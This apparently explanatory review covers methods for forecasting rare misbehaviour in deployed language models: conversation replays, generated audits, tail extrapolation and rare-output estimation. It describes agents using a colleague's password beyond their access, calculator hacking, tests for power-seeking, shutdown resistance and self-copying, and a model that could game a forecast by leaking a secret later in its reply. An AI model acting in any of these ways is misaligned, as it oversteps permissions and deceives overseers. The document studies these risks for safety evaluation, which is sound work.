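Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could do something similar by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic used to test its filters. People had these conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. About 63.9 per cent of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

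Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. With an error of this size, an outsider can still distinguish a problem that affects 1 in 1,000 turns from one that affects 1 in 100,000, but can't reliably tell whether a new model is 50 per cent worse than the last. OpenAI argues in a companion post for newer and broader public datasets. These would probably help, since WildChat predates much of today's use of tools and agents.

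### Probing and rate estimation

OpenAI says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain no example 37 per cent of the time. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million; the chance is about 10 per cent. Larger samples would help, and researchers have proposed ways to extrapolate to rates too low to measure directly, but neither would reveal a failure that only new tools or new uses can trigger.

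Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than counting a known one. To test whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new kinds, the researchers assumed that their audit would find every kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. This let them rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The evidence that the audit works before release is a single example, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which the audit found in a simulation that the researchers ran afterwards. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited because the behaviour was relatively common.

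OpenAI calls replaying conversations "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial tests, attacks by human testers and targeted work on rare, severe risks. Generated tests are much better for probing. A researcher who worries that an agent might borrow a colleague's password can create that situation a hundred times in an afternoon instead of waiting for it to come up in real traffic. One clear failure shows that the behaviour can happen, however unusual the scenario, although the researcher should check that the model did not treat it as a game.

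Combining the two methods can produce tests that are realistic but still unsuitable for estimating rates. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took the openings of 100 real coding sessions and had an auditor model continue each one towards a chosen temptation. In one scenario, the target model could not upload its work with its own password, but a colleague's was in a nearby file. Testing three target models in three scenarios gave 900 tests.

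A judge compared 90 of these tests with other real sessions and chose the test as more realistic 42 per cent of the time. It chose the sessions they came from 43 per cent of the time, and tests that Petri built from scratch 29 per cent of the time. No target said outright that it was in a test, and only 5 of the 900 transcripts contained even an uncertain suspicion. Yet the rate of misbehaviour ranged from 1 to 94 per cent, depending mostly on the scenario. The targets used the colleague's password in 1 to 6 per cent of tests, but that figure applies only to sessions in which the password is available and the target's own has failed. Nobody knows how often this happens in practice.

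Replays are better than generated prompts for estimating how often a behaviour occurs, as long as the behaviour is common enough and the simulated environment is accurate. They use real conversations at roughly their real frequencies, and the developer can check the forecast after release. The GPT-5.4 results suggest treating the forecasts as rough estimates that may be too low, and comparing them with the previous model's rates.

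The two methods also work well in sequence. If an agent misuses a password in a Petri test, the developer can write a grader for that behaviour and count how often it occurs in the replays. If it occurred in none of 200,000 replays, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 in 100,000 by the rule of three, even if the replays matched real use perfectly. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million such messages a day would have 1,500 cases a day.

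## Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test set

By the rule of three, a chat assistant that shows no failures in 100,000 test messages could still fail about 300 times a day if it handles ten million messages a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, a tester would need about 30 million test messages without a failure.

Counting failures ignores how close the model came to failing. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the probability of the harmful answer for each question, then using the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

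### Extending the highest scores

Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that the query produces the unwanted output. If that output is one fixed sentence, the tester can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If many different answers would be harmful, the tester has to estimate p by sampling many replies and counting the harmful ones.

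Elicitation probabilities range over many powers of ten, so the method converts each one to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, and 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.22. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for the highest scores,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

In other words, the scores have an exponential tail, which is the generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest test scores. One query in n exceeds the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n, so this score is

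Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))). (The paper prints a minus sign before b, which does not follow from its previous line.)

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a line on which 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 query in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Then a is −5.68 and b is −19.52. For 100,000 queries, Q is −1.41 and the forecast probability is 1.7 per cent. If the probabilities are written as powers of ten, the exponent is −6 for 1 query in 100 and −4 for 1 in 1,000, which is −6 divided by 1.5. Each further factor of ten divides the exponent by 1.5 again, giving −2.67 for 1 query in 10,000 and −1.78 for 1 in 100,000.

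This forecast is uncertain even if the line really is straight. A slope estimated from ten values has a standard error of about a third of its value. Varying the slope by two standard errors either way gives forecasts for the worst of 100,000 queries from about 0.1 to 9 per cent.

Extreme value theory only partly supports the straight line. Under the theory, the maxima of many distributions approach one of three families, and the line fits one of them. Jones and colleagues suggest that this family applies because trying more queries is like training a model for longer, which lowers its loss along a power law. This is only an analogy, so the case for the method depends on their experiments.

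### Results on generated queries

The first experiments used 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer, for a total of 1.9 million. The researchers then removed any query that already contained a key word from the answer.

Other experiments tested whether a model would choose to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote these tests, which consisted of 107 multiple-choice questions and about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives its assistant).

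Jones and colleagues divided the generated queries into small test sets and large "deployment" sets. To forecast the highest elicitation probability, they used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest extrapolation was by a factor of 900. They also forecast the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold, and the chance of at least one unwanted output if the model answers each query once. That chance can be high even if every query is fairly safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an unwanted output, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

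The simpler method used for comparison fits a normal distribution to all the test scores. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from the original powers of ten.

| Forecast | Error factor, line through highest scores | Error factor, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, highest probability | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous substances, share above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
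| Dangerous substances, chance of any unwanted output | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions, highest probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions, share above a threshold | 11 | 12,500 |

The line was clearly better than the normal distribution, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 47. For dangerous substances, 72 per cent of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, to a factor of 22 with 1,000 test queries. The line's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the normal distribution.

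The normal distribution is also a weak baseline, because its fit depends mostly on ordinary queries. A stronger baseline is the assumption that the worst deployment query will be no worse than the worst test query. Jones and colleagues compared the line with this assumption in a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries per setting, where they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for the key word. The line was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and the assumption by about 3. When the highest probability was below 50 per cent in the test and above it in deployment, the line predicted the change 75 per cent of the time, though that figure does not include false alarms.

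These results are good evidence that the method can forecast the results of more queries from the same generator. But a deployment of ten million messages a day is more than 100 times as large as any set on which Jones and colleagues checked the highest probability. They argue that reaching such scales takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but the line has to stay straight over that extra distance, where they had no data.

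### Estimating rare outputs directly

A different approach is to estimate the small probability itself. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a chosen target token the model's most likely next token. The inputs were sequences of independently drawn tokens, such as English words in random order. The models had only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could run each on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and check the estimates against them. They kept targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000 inputs, too few to observe most of the targets even once.

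Two of the methods used importance sampling to favour input tokens that make the target more likely. One chose each token independently. The other changed one token at a time, which let it find tokens that have this effect only in combination.

Two further methods extrapolated from the model's activations without searching for an input that produces the target. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the activations just before the model's output for 65,000 ordinary inputs. It splits each record into a part that points towards the target and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder to make about 4.3 billion artificial records, and calculates the share that would produce the target. This calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

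Importance sampling did better on average than Quadratic Logit Decomposition at every model size. On the four-layer model, the typical error was a factor of about 5 for the better importance-sampling method, 9 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 14 for guessing the same probability for every target. Wu and Hilton calculated all these errors after applying a correction, partly because many estimates were zero. They fitted the correction using the true probabilities, which a developer testing a real model would not have.

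Despite the result, Wu and Hilton want more work on activations, because importance sampling works only if it can find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from the input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers. A model that misbehaves only when given convincing signs of real use could be similarly hard to catch by search. But Quadratic Logit Decomposition stopped improving with more data, which suggests that its independence assumption was wrong.

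*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces that assumption with multilevel splitting, applied to activations instead of traffic. The method starts from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations and moves in stages towards those that produce the target. The paper also criticises the correction based on true probabilities, and proposes a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. With roughly equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates, the new method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could score better because it tended to overestimate. Both methods still depend on a distribution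 learned from ordinary inputs, so neither provides direct evidence about activations that only an unusual input would cause.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single query. The method adds a vector to a model's activations to create a less safe version, then samples replies from that version. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method could replace the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used in most of their experiments, which miss harmful answers with different wording. It requires access to the model's weights, and a judge model's mistakes about which replies are harmful carry over into the estimate.

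The results also show that testing only one reply per question can miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the questions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a broader set of tools from statistical physics for finding and studying such outputs.

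### When the worst failures have another cause

Extrapolating from the highest scores in a test works only if the same mechanism produces the even higher scores outside it. In the worked example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries was 1.7 per cent. Suppose 1 query in 20,000 contains a trick that makes the model comply 90 per cent of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95 per cent chance of containing no such query, and the other queries' scores may not reveal the trick. About five such queries would appear among 100,000, so the true worst case would be more than 50 times the forecast. At the same rate, ten million messages a day would lead to 450 failures a day from these queries.

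Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. The unwanted output was a reply beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. It was too low by a factor of about 60 for one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error.

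They divide the forecast error into three parts. With the standard fitting method, random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low, and makes it too low if the tail is heavier than exponential. A rare, dangerous kind of input that is missing from the test also makes it too low. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, apparently an earlier version of the work, described overestimates as typical and as the safer kind of error. The WildChat result suggests that developers can't count on the forecast being too high.

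If the scores on common inputs carry no information about the rare ones, no method of drawing the line can make up for the missing inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Especially strong attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training reduced the error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

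This is promising for kinds of attack that a developer already has examples of. But the large training sets contained the rare attacks, and the researchers tested the model only on new sets with the same kinds of attack. They also warn that a model could lower its scores without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They looked for this in about 8,000 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 from the original model.

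Generated queries can cause a similar error if they differ from what people ask. Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the password experiment on the original model with only the mildest family of attacks in the test and the others in deployment. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance, yet have worst cases arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment.

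Wording alone can greatly change the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used the model Grok-3 to write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent. A generator that mostly produces certain phrasings could therefore miss the most dangerous ones, even if it covers every topic.

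Angell and colleagues report that their estimates accurately predicted the worst case on unseen queries, but this test was easy. They put 30 per cent of the rewordings in the test set and 70 per cent in the deployment set, so the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large. If they split the rewordings individually at random, as they appear to have done, almost every question had versions in both sets.

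Like Bloom's elicitation rates, a forecast for queries on one topic has to be converted to real traffic. If 1 message in 100,000 asks about a particular poison, a service with ten million messages a day receives 100 such queries daily and takes almost three years to receive 100,000 of them.

### Checking a forecast after release

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study differences between test and deployment queries, and that attackers may adapt to a model. They hope past queries will often resemble future ones, which would let developers take test queries from earlier use or a small trial release. Deployment Simulation already collects conversations in this way, though a small sample could still lack a rare kind of attack.

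They also point out that the main alternative, searching for failures by optimisation, can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place. This is a fair argument for using both methods, but it does not make the forecast more accurate.

Their most useful suggestion is to keep measuring after release. The highest elicitation probability so far shows how close the model has come to failing, and new queries can improve the fitted line. A developer could go further and record the forecast before release, then check it on a random sample of real queries, much as a bank counts the days when its losses exceed its value at risk. This could reveal that the forecast was too low before the model had produced any harmful answers. In the worked example, 1 query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability above about 0.2 per cent, so about ten queries in a sample of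 100,000 should exceed that level. If 20 or more did, the forecast would almost certainly be too low, because chance alone would produce that many only about 0.3 per cent of the time if the queries were independent.

The same sample can test the forecast at several scales. As Schwarzer and Niekum explain, the highest of a million scores tests the forecast for a million queries, the tenth highest tests it for 100,000, and the hundredth highest for 10,000. The highest score is the most relevant to the worst failures but also varies most by chance. If the forecast is wrong, reading the queries with unexpectedly high scores would help explain why. If most share a feature that the test lacked, the developer has probably found a missing mechanism. If they look like the test queries, the line probably had the wrong slope.

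A sample of 100,000 would still have a 99 per cent chance of missing a kind of query that occurs once in ten million messages. The developer therefore also needs to run a classifier over all the traffic to find actual failures, and compare their number with the forecast. If the forecast was one failure a year, two unrelated failures in the first month would be strong evidence against it, because the chance of two or more would be about 0.3 per cent. This check works only if the classifier can detect the failures, and it may have been trained on examples from a generator that also missed them.
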